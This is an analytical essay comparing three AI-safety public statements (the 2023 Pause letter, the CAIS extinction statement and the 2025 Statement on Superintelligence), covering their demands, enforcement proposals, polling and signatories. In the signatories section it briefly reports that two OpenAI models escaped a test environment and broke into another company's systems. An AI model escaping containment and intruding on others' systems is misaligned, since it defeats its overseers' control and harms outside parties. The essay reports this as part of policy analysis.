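# The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence compared with the 2023 Pause letter and the CAIS statement on extinction risk

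## What the three documents say and why each was written

The Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* (the 2025 Statement), a thirty-word public declaration, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until both scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it.

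In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which also published the 2025 statement, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the Pause letter), an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement), a single sentence that puts the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. All three documents are short and have no legal force. An organisation drafted each one and circulated it for signature, hoping that the signatories' names would give it influence.

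The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. It began in May 2014 with a launch event at MIT, according to FLI's *Our history*. Its president is Max Tegmark of MIT and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, both physicists. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, works on what it calls societal-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and efforts to draw more people into the field.

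### The Pause letter

The letter followed a hectic few months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray's article for the University of California. In February a Microsoft chatbot told a technology journalist to leave his wife. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, the model that became the letter's yardstick. The company said GPT-4 showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

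FLI dated its letter 22 March, eight days after that announcement. Most people heard of it a week later: DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) appeared on 29 March and gave that day as the publication date. FLI had circulated the text under embargo, and someone shared it on social media too early. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI-focused NGOs and experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

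The Pause letter, at about 600 words, is by far the longest of the three documents, and it builds up to its demand in stages. It first says that AI labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can reliably control. It then asks whether to let machines flood public discussion with propaganda, whether to automate every job, including the fulfilling ones, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It does not answer these questions directly, but it insists that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide them.

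The Pause letter then states that developers should build powerful AI only once there is good reason for confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that this confidence must be stronger when the possible effects are larger. The 2025 Statement also places the burden of proof on the builder, but in the 2023 letter the idea was a brief passage in the middle of a call for an immediate pause.

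The Pause letter connects its principle to its demand by quoting OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. The letter responds, "That point is now." But it asks for more than OpenAI had offered, since it calls for a pause and OpenAI's limit would still have allowed growth.

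The Pause letter calls on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, before anyone can use it, so the pause would not have affected existing products. The letter says the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs cannot arrange this quickly, it says, governments should impose a moratorium.

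The Pause letter proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard from criminal trials that is very demanding for software that, according to the letter, nobody understands. The letter also called for research to shift towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and it specified that the pause would not apply to AI development in general.

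The letter also has a programme for government, which developers and policymakers were to speed up at the same time:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar tools, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
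- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The 2023 Pause letter ends hopefully, with the prospect of a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has and gets time to adapt. A footnote lists technologies that society has already paused, including human cloning and human germline modification.

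Neither "extinction" nor "superintelligence" appears in the body of the letter, though a footnote cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The letter's concerns range from misinformation and lost jobs to loss of control, and FLI's explanations that week were just as broad. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, an issue of FLI's newsletter, Akhil (2023) summarized the message as "Our societies need time to adapt" and listed bias, intellectual property theft and environmental damage among the harms. The FLI FAQ instead emphasized a "central hope" that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate. FLI believed that the labs wanted to slow down but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a simultaneous commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

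Six months after the Pause letter was published, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. That is easy to say in hindsight, but within days of publication FLI had conceded in its FAQ that the governance work would take longer than six months, and had argued that the proposal could help "channel the political will" for it. So FLI also meant to move opinion from the start, even though the letter reads as an instruction to a handful of companies.

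### The CAIS statement

By late May 2023 the heads of those companies were asking for regulation themselves. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month. Sam Altman of OpenAI also told a Senate hearing that the risks justified government intervention, and he and two colleagues proposed an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May to speak more freely about the dangers.

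The CAIS statement, released on 30 May, is a single 22-word sentence. It says that reducing the danger of AI causing human extinction "should be a global priority", and it ranks that danger with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. It calls for no specific action and gives no estimate of how likely extinction is or when it might happen. It also doesn't say whether to stop building advanced AI or build it more carefully. This allowed people on both sides of that question to sign it, including the heads of the three companies.

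Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies. He said CAIS had not wanted to press for a long list of possible remedies because that "dilutes the message". The Pause letter, published only two months earlier, had proposed protocols and a long list of institutions. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions and global action on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but he left these proposals out of the text people signed.

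In a short preamble to its one-sentence statement, CAIS writes that it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. The statement was meant to make that easier. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private, and blamed a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" held such views. CAIS's launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, describes the aim as moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming extreme.

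The preamble also aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take these risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A hundred researchers may each be worried but keep quiet because each believes they are nearly alone. A public list of names can show them that others are worried too and make them more willing to speak, even if it changes nobody's opinion about AI.

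### The 2025 Statement

Two and a half years later FLI tried again, launching the 2025 Statement on 22 October 2025. FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* confirms the date, and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) came out the same day. FLI's website also gives two other dates. Its list of open letters dates the Statement 22 September 2025, and the page that now holds the launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, is dated 27 March 2026.

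The main change in AI was in the companies' declared ambition. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all actively pursuing superintelligence by then, and Altman was describing OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company". The organisers told TIME that they had mounted a new campaign with a narrower focus because superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years. The statement is more cautious on timing and mentions only the companies' stated goal of building superintelligence "in the coming decade".

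The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The Statement sets no time limit and lists no protocols or institutions.

As in 2023, a preamble comes before the statement. It says that "innovative AI tools" may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then distinguishes superintelligence from those tools. It lists the harms superintelligence could bring: people becoming economically obsolete and losing power; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; risks to national security; and finally "even potential human extinction". The CAIS statement's single sentence focused on extinction. FLI's broader list also gives a reason to support the statement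 to people who find extinction far-fetched but worry about mass unemployment or a few companies holding enormous power.

The definition of superintelligence quoted at the start also comes from the preamble, and FLI did not follow it strictly. Hardin's definition in the press release is less demanding, requiring only that AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Tegmark argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025) that the terms can be left loose because experts and legislators can work out the legal wording once there is political will for a ban, as they did with laws against child pornography. Critics regard the loose terms as the Statement's main weakness.

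Tegmark also wanted the 2025 Statement to make the public aware of a split among people who care about AI safety, which he called "a key goal" though the text only hints at it. Some want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first, safely, and others do not want anyone to race towards it. Members of both groups had signed the CAIS statement, but the 2025 Statement "conveniently separates" them, he wrote. Aguirre told TIME that the only thing likely to stop the companies was a "widespread realization" throughout society that people do not want superintelligence. FLI released a US poll alongside the Statement to show that many already felt this way. In it, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark presented the second figure as "95%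 of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of racing, so the 64% figure, which is still a clear majority, is sounder.

### A shared preamble

The preambles of the CAIS statement and the 2025 Statement share much of their wording. Both introduce a "succinct statement below" and state the aim to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures who". The phrase continues "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously" in the CAIS preamble and "oppose a rush to superintelligence" in FLI's. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* quoted the CAIS wording in May 2023, so FLI could have drawn on it.

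There is no record of whether FLI copied the sentence on purpose, but the two campaigns had similar ideas about how such a document works. TIME reported that FLI kept the text minimal to attract a broad set of signatories, which is close to what Hendrycks had said about his 22-word statement. Aguirre's diagnosis was also close to Hendrycks's. He said "The beliefs are already there," but that people were not "feeling free to state their beliefs out loud".

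The 2025 Statement can be read as combining the form of the CAIS statement with a demand for action like the Pause letter's. CAIS made a similar comparison in its newsletter, writing that its own statement had sought consensus about risk, FLI's Pause letter had called for a specific policy, and the new statement does some of both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 Statement, places it "in between" the other two in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

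Supporters disagree about how literally to take the demand. Mowshowitz treats the Statement as a way to create common knowledge and says it does not request any detailed policy. Russell, quoted by Hardin, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The Statement calls for a "prohibition", but the conditions for lifting it leave a way for development to go ahead, which makes Russell's description less surprising.

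The 2025 Statement also does not specify who should impose the prohibition. Unlike the Pause letter, it does not address the labs, although Nolan reported it as a call for the leading labs to halt. A prohibition normally needs a government to enforce it, and Aguirre told TIME that he thought regulation was necessary.

| | Pause letter | CAIS statement | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | About 600 words | 22 words, plus preamble | 30 words, plus preamble |
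| **Type of claim** | Demand for a temporary stop, with a programme of safety and governance work | Ranking of a risk | Demand for a prohibition with two exit conditions |
| **Addressee** | All AI labs; governments if the labs do not act | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though a prohibition implies governments |
| **Stated purpose** | Give society time to adapt and labs a chance to coordinate on safety | Make severe risks easier to discuss; create common knowledge of expert concern | Create common knowledge of opposition to a rush to superintelligence |

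## How a six-month pause became a prohibition with conditions

Both of FLI's demands would stop companies from training certain AI systems, but they have little else in common as rules. A rule to stop an activity needs to specify what brings a project under it (the trigger), whom it binds, how long it lasts, what ends it (the exit condition), how outsiders can check compliance, and what people may still do. The CAIS statement specifies none of these because it ranks a risk and doesn't ask anyone to stop anything.

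| | Pause letter | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| **Addressee** | All AI labs, with governments as the fallback | None named |
| **Duration** | At least six months | No end date |
| **Exit condition** | None, apart from the passing of time | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
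| **Verification** | "Public and verifiable", with no method given | None |
| **Still allowed** | Existing products, training up to GPT-4's level, other AI research | Everything short of superintelligence |

The Pause letter called for a pause of at least six months on training the next generation of models. The 2025 Statement had a more specific target and called for a prohibition with no end date on developing superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. On a narrow reading, every AI company could have complied with the Statement on the day it was published without cancelling any projects.

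FLI's launch material does not explain the change. The closest it comes is Hardin's line in the press release that "rather than slowing down AI development" prominent figures want "secure innovation through controllable AI tools". FLI may have wanted to avoid sounding opposed to AI in general, though this is a guess. The organisers told TIME that superintelligence could be a year or two away, which explains why they chose that target. It explains less well why they wanted a prohibition, since a pause would also have given more time.

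### What happens if nobody does anything

If governments had made both demands law and then done nothing more, the 2023 pause would have lapsed on 22 September 2023, six months after the date on the letter, whether or not anyone had written the safety protocols. The words "at least" allowed for an extension, but someone would have had to persuade governments to grant one. The 2025 prohibition would still be in force, because it ends only when someone shows that both of its conditions hold.

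Replacing the time limit with conditions changes who benefits from a stalemate. If experts argue for years about whether a system is safe, a six-month pause ends and developers can resume work, while a conditional prohibition stays in force. The Pause letter did include the principle that labs should build powerful AI only with good reason for confidence in its safety, but the six-month limit did nothing to enforce it. The 2025 Statement makes that principle the rule and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence.

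### Two training runs

If a lab in mid-2023 had planned a training run slightly larger than GPT-4's, the Pause letter would plainly have covered it. The 2025 Statement would not have, because a slightly better GPT-4 does not outperform all humans at anywhere near all cognitive tasks. The head of the lab could have signed the CAIS statement and started the run the same day without contradiction.

The CAIS statement again has no bearing on whether a frontier training run in late 2026 goes ahead. The Pause letter's trigger would easily cover the run, if anyone had renewed the demand. The 2025 Statement covers it only if the run counts as "development of superintelligence", and the text leaves that open. If development means every deliberate step towards superintelligence, a company that has declared superintelligence its goal is already in breach, perhaps with all of its frontier research. If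 it means only the run that produces such a system, a regulator would have to predict a model's abilities before training.

Whether the prohibition applies also depends on how superintelligence is defined. If the 2026 model beat every human at most cognitive tasks but stayed worse than some people at a sizeable minority of them, it would be superintelligence under the press release's looser definition ("most" tasks) but not under the preamble's ("essentially all"). A company's lawyers would use the preamble's definition, while its opponents would use the press release's.

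Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, seems like a practical basis for deciding which runs to restrict, because a lab can count it in advance. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called compute "a good proxy" for how powerful a system is and said a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

That proxy has weakened. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. His remarks were reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models. Anthropic had treated that number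 as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety bill SB 53, but since June it has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

The disclosure came with an essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that discusses a different measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. Labs would agree on limits and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. Like the 2025 Statement, the proposal calls for a stop that ends when a condition is met, but labs would adopt it voluntarily. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model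 to write code and solve scientific problems.

So no available measure corresponds closely to "superintelligence". A regulator could still use compute as a rough filter, with a threshold low enough to catch dangerous training runs, though it would also catch many harmless ones.

### Who decides that scientists agree?

The first condition for lifting the prohibition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Statement does not specify who would declare this consensus or what share of scientists would have to agree. "Broad" presumably means that a handful of dissenters could not block it. But if 80% of AI researchers were satisfied and the other 20% included several of the most respected people in the field, both sides could claim that the text supports them.

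The wording is also demanding because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which means predicting how developers will behave as well as judging their methods. A researcher might accept that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it.

It is also unclear which scientists count. Many of those who know the most about frontier systems work for the companies that want to build them, and scientists elsewhere have less access. In the poll that FLI released with the Statement, adults ranked international scientific organisations first among those who should decide on superhuman AI, followed by government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. That suggests a role for a standing international panel, though FLI did not include one in the Statement.

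The condition has not yet been met by any reasonable measure. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite this result in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They suggest the condition might eventually be met if a research field had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend) and there were an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it.

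### What would count as public buy-in?

The second condition, "strong public buy-in", does not specify which public, what level of support, or who would measure it. A referendum, a legislative vote or favorable polls could all count as buy-in, but so far there have only been polls.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the poll Bryson Gillette ran for FLI, sorted respondents by whether they were "bought in". The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the preamble's definition. The description gave both the promised benefits and the warnings.

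The firm asked how superhuman AI should be developed and classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in". That group includes the 30% who said nobody should ever build it, which leaves about 34% who would allow it only once someone has confirmed that it is safe and controllable. Another 16% were "ambiguous", and 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

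The press release says that 64% want no superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe, but omits that nearly half of them chose "never". On a different question in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% also support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, while 73% support "slow, heavily regulated" development. People rated these two approaches separately, so at least 37% must have backed both, and neither figure shows which they would choose over the other.

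FLI says the 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but the answer those people gave was that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible". Tegmark gets his figure of 95% who don't want a race by subtracting that 5% from 100%. The 95% includes the 16% who were ambiguous and about 11% who wanted development through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well as "as quickly as possible" does. Nobody asked these people about a race, so their answers don't show that they want superintelligence without one.

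The breakdown also shows that the two exit conditions are linked. If scientists agreed on safety, the 34% who were waiting for proof might give their support. Adding everyone who was ambiguous or already in favor would bring support to about 66%, with 30% still opposed. The Statement leaves others to decide whether 66% is "strong" buy-in. The breakdown also covers only one country, with about 4% of the world's people.

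Later polls show less support for a complete stop. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has no connection to FLI, offered US adults four options for what AI companies should do. In September 2026, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Far more, 86%, supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had the same main finding that month, that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it.

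These results fit with FLI's if people distinguish between AI and superintelligence, as the 2025 Statement does. They also suggest that support for stopping falls when slowing down is also an option. This problem was milder for the Pause letter. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it, in a poll that also gave respondents some of the case against one.

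### What enforcement would involve

Scher and colleagues wrote their paper to describe what the 2025 Statement's prohibition "could look like in practice". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their paper is the most concrete version of the demand so far, though FLI did not commission it.

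The United States and China would lead a coalition that sets two limits on training compute. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while runs below 10²² would be unrestricted.

To enforce this, governments would find the world's AI chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones.

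The coalition would also ban some research, because limits on compute become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. Anthropic's figures make the problem look more urgent. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called them "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the largest may well have used more compute.

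### Objections and replies

This plan partly answers the complaint that the Statement is too vague, since it puts the demand into numbers. It also shows how far the demand might reach. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both already in public use in 2025, took about four and five times as much computation to train as the plan would permit. People could go on using them, but nobody could train new models on that scale. This is hard to reconcile with a press release's promise not to slow AI development. Tegmark thinks political will should come first and legal definitions later. That is a normal way to campaign, but it means that people sign before they know how much they are asking governments to ban.

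Another worry is that the prohibition would never end. Russell says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" and treats it like the safety requirements for other dangerous technologies. That is fair if developers can eventually meet the requirement. But if nobody can ever show that a system far more capable than its testers is safe, the requirement would amount to a permanent ban.

Scher and colleagues expect a halt that could last decades. They grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that can last a long time but can also end early. Some people at AI companies think the wait could be much shorter because AI itself could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that systems good enough to solve it may already be dangerous. This may be the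 most important disagreement, because the case for a long prohibition is much weaker if automated safety research works.

Some people fear the enforcement more than the technology. A body that tracks every large group of chips and monitors thousands of researchers would have a lot of power, and the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. The proposal acknowledges the danger of authoritarian abuse but argues that the present course is worse, since control of superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people. That argument works only for those who believe someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts this would be accepting the certain harm of surveillance for a speculative benefit.

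The problem of rivals catching up has become harder since 2023. FLI could then reply that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", but that reply does not work for a prohibition with no end date. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. They propose bringing in almost every state, with sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures against those that refuse. They admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to this, and that a secret state project might escape detection. The 2025 Statement does not mention verification, so it offers no solution to these problems.

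Finally, even a prohibition that worked perfectly would mean losing some of AI's benefits. FLI replies that specialised tools can deliver most of what people want from AI in health, energy and education. Scher and colleagues allow for such tools by exempting uses like self-driving cars, but they concede that their agreement would give up some beneficial capabilities. Nobody knows how much narrower systems would leave undone. In FLI's own poll, 67% of adults thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Many of them must also have been among the 64% who withheld their buy-in.

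## Who signed, who did not, and how signatures were gathered

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the CAIS statement, but none of them signed either of FLI's texts. The CAIS statement was also the only one of the three documents that asked nothing specific of their companies. This probably explains much of why they signed it and not the others, though people sign and refuse for many reasons, and the organisers were not all seeking the same signatories.

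### Three recruiting strategies

Weeks before publishing the Pause letter, FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry for signatures, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). It then let anyone sign through a form on its website. The famous names came mostly from technology and research. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI and three DeepMind researchers, along with Bengio and Russell. The forum post *FLI open letter* also listed the historian Yuval Noah Harari. On 29 March 2023 Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures, and two days later FLI said that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed.

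The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cared more about its signatories' authority than their number. It released its one-sentence statement with more than 350 signatures, by Roose's count, and sorted them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It listed Hinton and Bengio first, followed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Soon after them, it listed OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, two senior Microsoft executives, Bill Gates, a US congressman and professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

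For the 2025 Statement, FLI again recruited scientists and added people who agree on very little else. Hardin named the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. Religious leaders signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. According to Fortune (2025), so did Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI then sought mass support, which neither 2023 document had relied on as much.

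### How many people signed, and who checked

The Pause letter's signature count seems to have shrunk. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures within two months of publication, while FLI's page for the letter shows 31,810. Perhaps the larger figure counted every submission and FLI later removed the names it could not confirm, but FLI does not explain the difference on that page.

About 800 people had signed the 2025 Statement at launch by some counts, and more than 1,000 by Fortune's. Over 15,000 signed on the first day the form was open to the public, and within weeks FLI's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures. In July 2026 the Statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. FLI's list of its open letters later showed 134,015.

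Neither page explains the gap. Ordinary growth probably doesn't explain it, since the total had risen by only about 6,000 between autumn 2025 and the following July. FLI may have added signatures from another organisation's petition, as it did with Ekō's, but this is a guess. The lower figure is safer to quote because FLI says where part of it came from.

The Pause letter carried false names in its first days, and this embarrassed FLI. In its FAQ, FLI blamed the broken embargo, which it said had given pranksters time to add people who had never signed. FLI said it had since improved its process and that every signatory at the top of the list was genuine, but this left open how many names further down were false.

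FLI says on another of its open-letter pages that it now checks published signatures by verifying email addresses, filtering out spam and duplicates, and having a member of its vetting team review each name. This should catch most pranks, although control of an email address does not prove that somebody is a professor. CAIS faced less risk of fake signatures at launch because it had collected its names privately. Signatures collected through a partner such as Ekō presumably also depend on the partner's checks.

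### The laboratory heads

In the table below, a dash means that there is no known signature. It does not mean that the person refused.

| | Pause letter | CAIS statement | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yoshua Bengio** | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Stuart Russell** | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Geoffrey Hinton** | — | Signed | Signed |
| **Elon Musk** | Signed | — | — |
| **Steve Wozniak** | Signed | — | Signed |
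| **Yuval Noah Harari** | Signed | — | Signed |
| **Sam Altman** | — | Signed | — |
| **Demis Hassabis** | — | Signed | — |
| **Dario Amodei** | — | Signed | — |
| **Mustafa Suleyman** | — | Signed | — |

Suleyman ran the start-up Inflection AI when he signed in 2023 and now leads AI at Microsoft.

There is good evidence that the laboratory heads chose not to sign the 2025 Statement. Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies and that none accepted. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) also found no signatures from the leadership of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and none at all from Meta or Musk's xAI.

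FLI did get signatures from a few company heads, but none of them was running one of the leading laboratories when he signed. Mostaque signed the Pause letter while running Stability AI, and he also signed the CAIS statement. Musk signed the Pause letter a few months before he announced xAI. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed the 2025 Statement.

Very few of the laboratories' employees signed in 2025 either. FLI found six signatories at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. The OpenAI signatories included the researcher Leo Gao, according to Particle News' *Hundreds sign cross-spectrum call to prohibit superintelligent AI development*.

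Nine months later, Gao and more than a thousand other laboratory employees signed a different statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools the world would need to slow automated AI research. They do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

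This comparison makes it hard to believe that the laboratories' staff were unworried in 2025. They may have become more worried since then, especially after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Fear for their careers probably also discouraged them from signing in 2025. Tegmark said that someone at a top company would have signed the 2025 Statement if not for the professional consequences, and 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously.

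Still, the demand seems to explain most of the difference. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the 2026 signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A common defence is that a company cannot safely stop alone while its rivals carry on. That was a fair reason to hesitate over a voluntary pause, but it is a weaker objection to the 2025 Statement, which calls for a prohibition and does not ask anyone to stop first.

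### What the Pause letter's signatories thought they were endorsing

Even people who signed often disagreed with the text. Struckman and Kupiec, writing for a course at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories of the Pause letter. They took the first hundred with public addresses and added nearly all the early signatories from MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and the researchers interviewed 21 of them. The group included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives from five continents.

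Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

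People signed the Pause letter because they wanted to slow a reckless AI race and thought a public letter would get attention. Some wanted to influence developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which is close to what FLI had hoped. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference without them. Others wanted to alert the public.

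Most of them also did not share the most extreme fears expressed in the letter. They talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and software that its own makers did not understand. A few, such as the programmer James Koppel, worried most about existential risk.

About a quarter of the people contacted replied, and those with strong or unusual views may have been the most likely to reply, so the study cannot show what share of all signatories doubted the pause. But it does show that serious experts could sign the letter while rejecting the pause as policy, since even a small sample included repeated cases. The Pause letter's many signatures are better evidence of alarm about the pace of AI than of support for a six-month moratorium.

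CAIS largely avoided this problem by making no demand, but it came back with the 2025 Statement.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark wanted the 2025 Statement to separate two groups that had signed the CAIS statement together. He calls them Camp A and Camp B. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because its members think that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable. Camp B opposes any race, because superintelligence might be uncontrollable or leave people powerless or dead.

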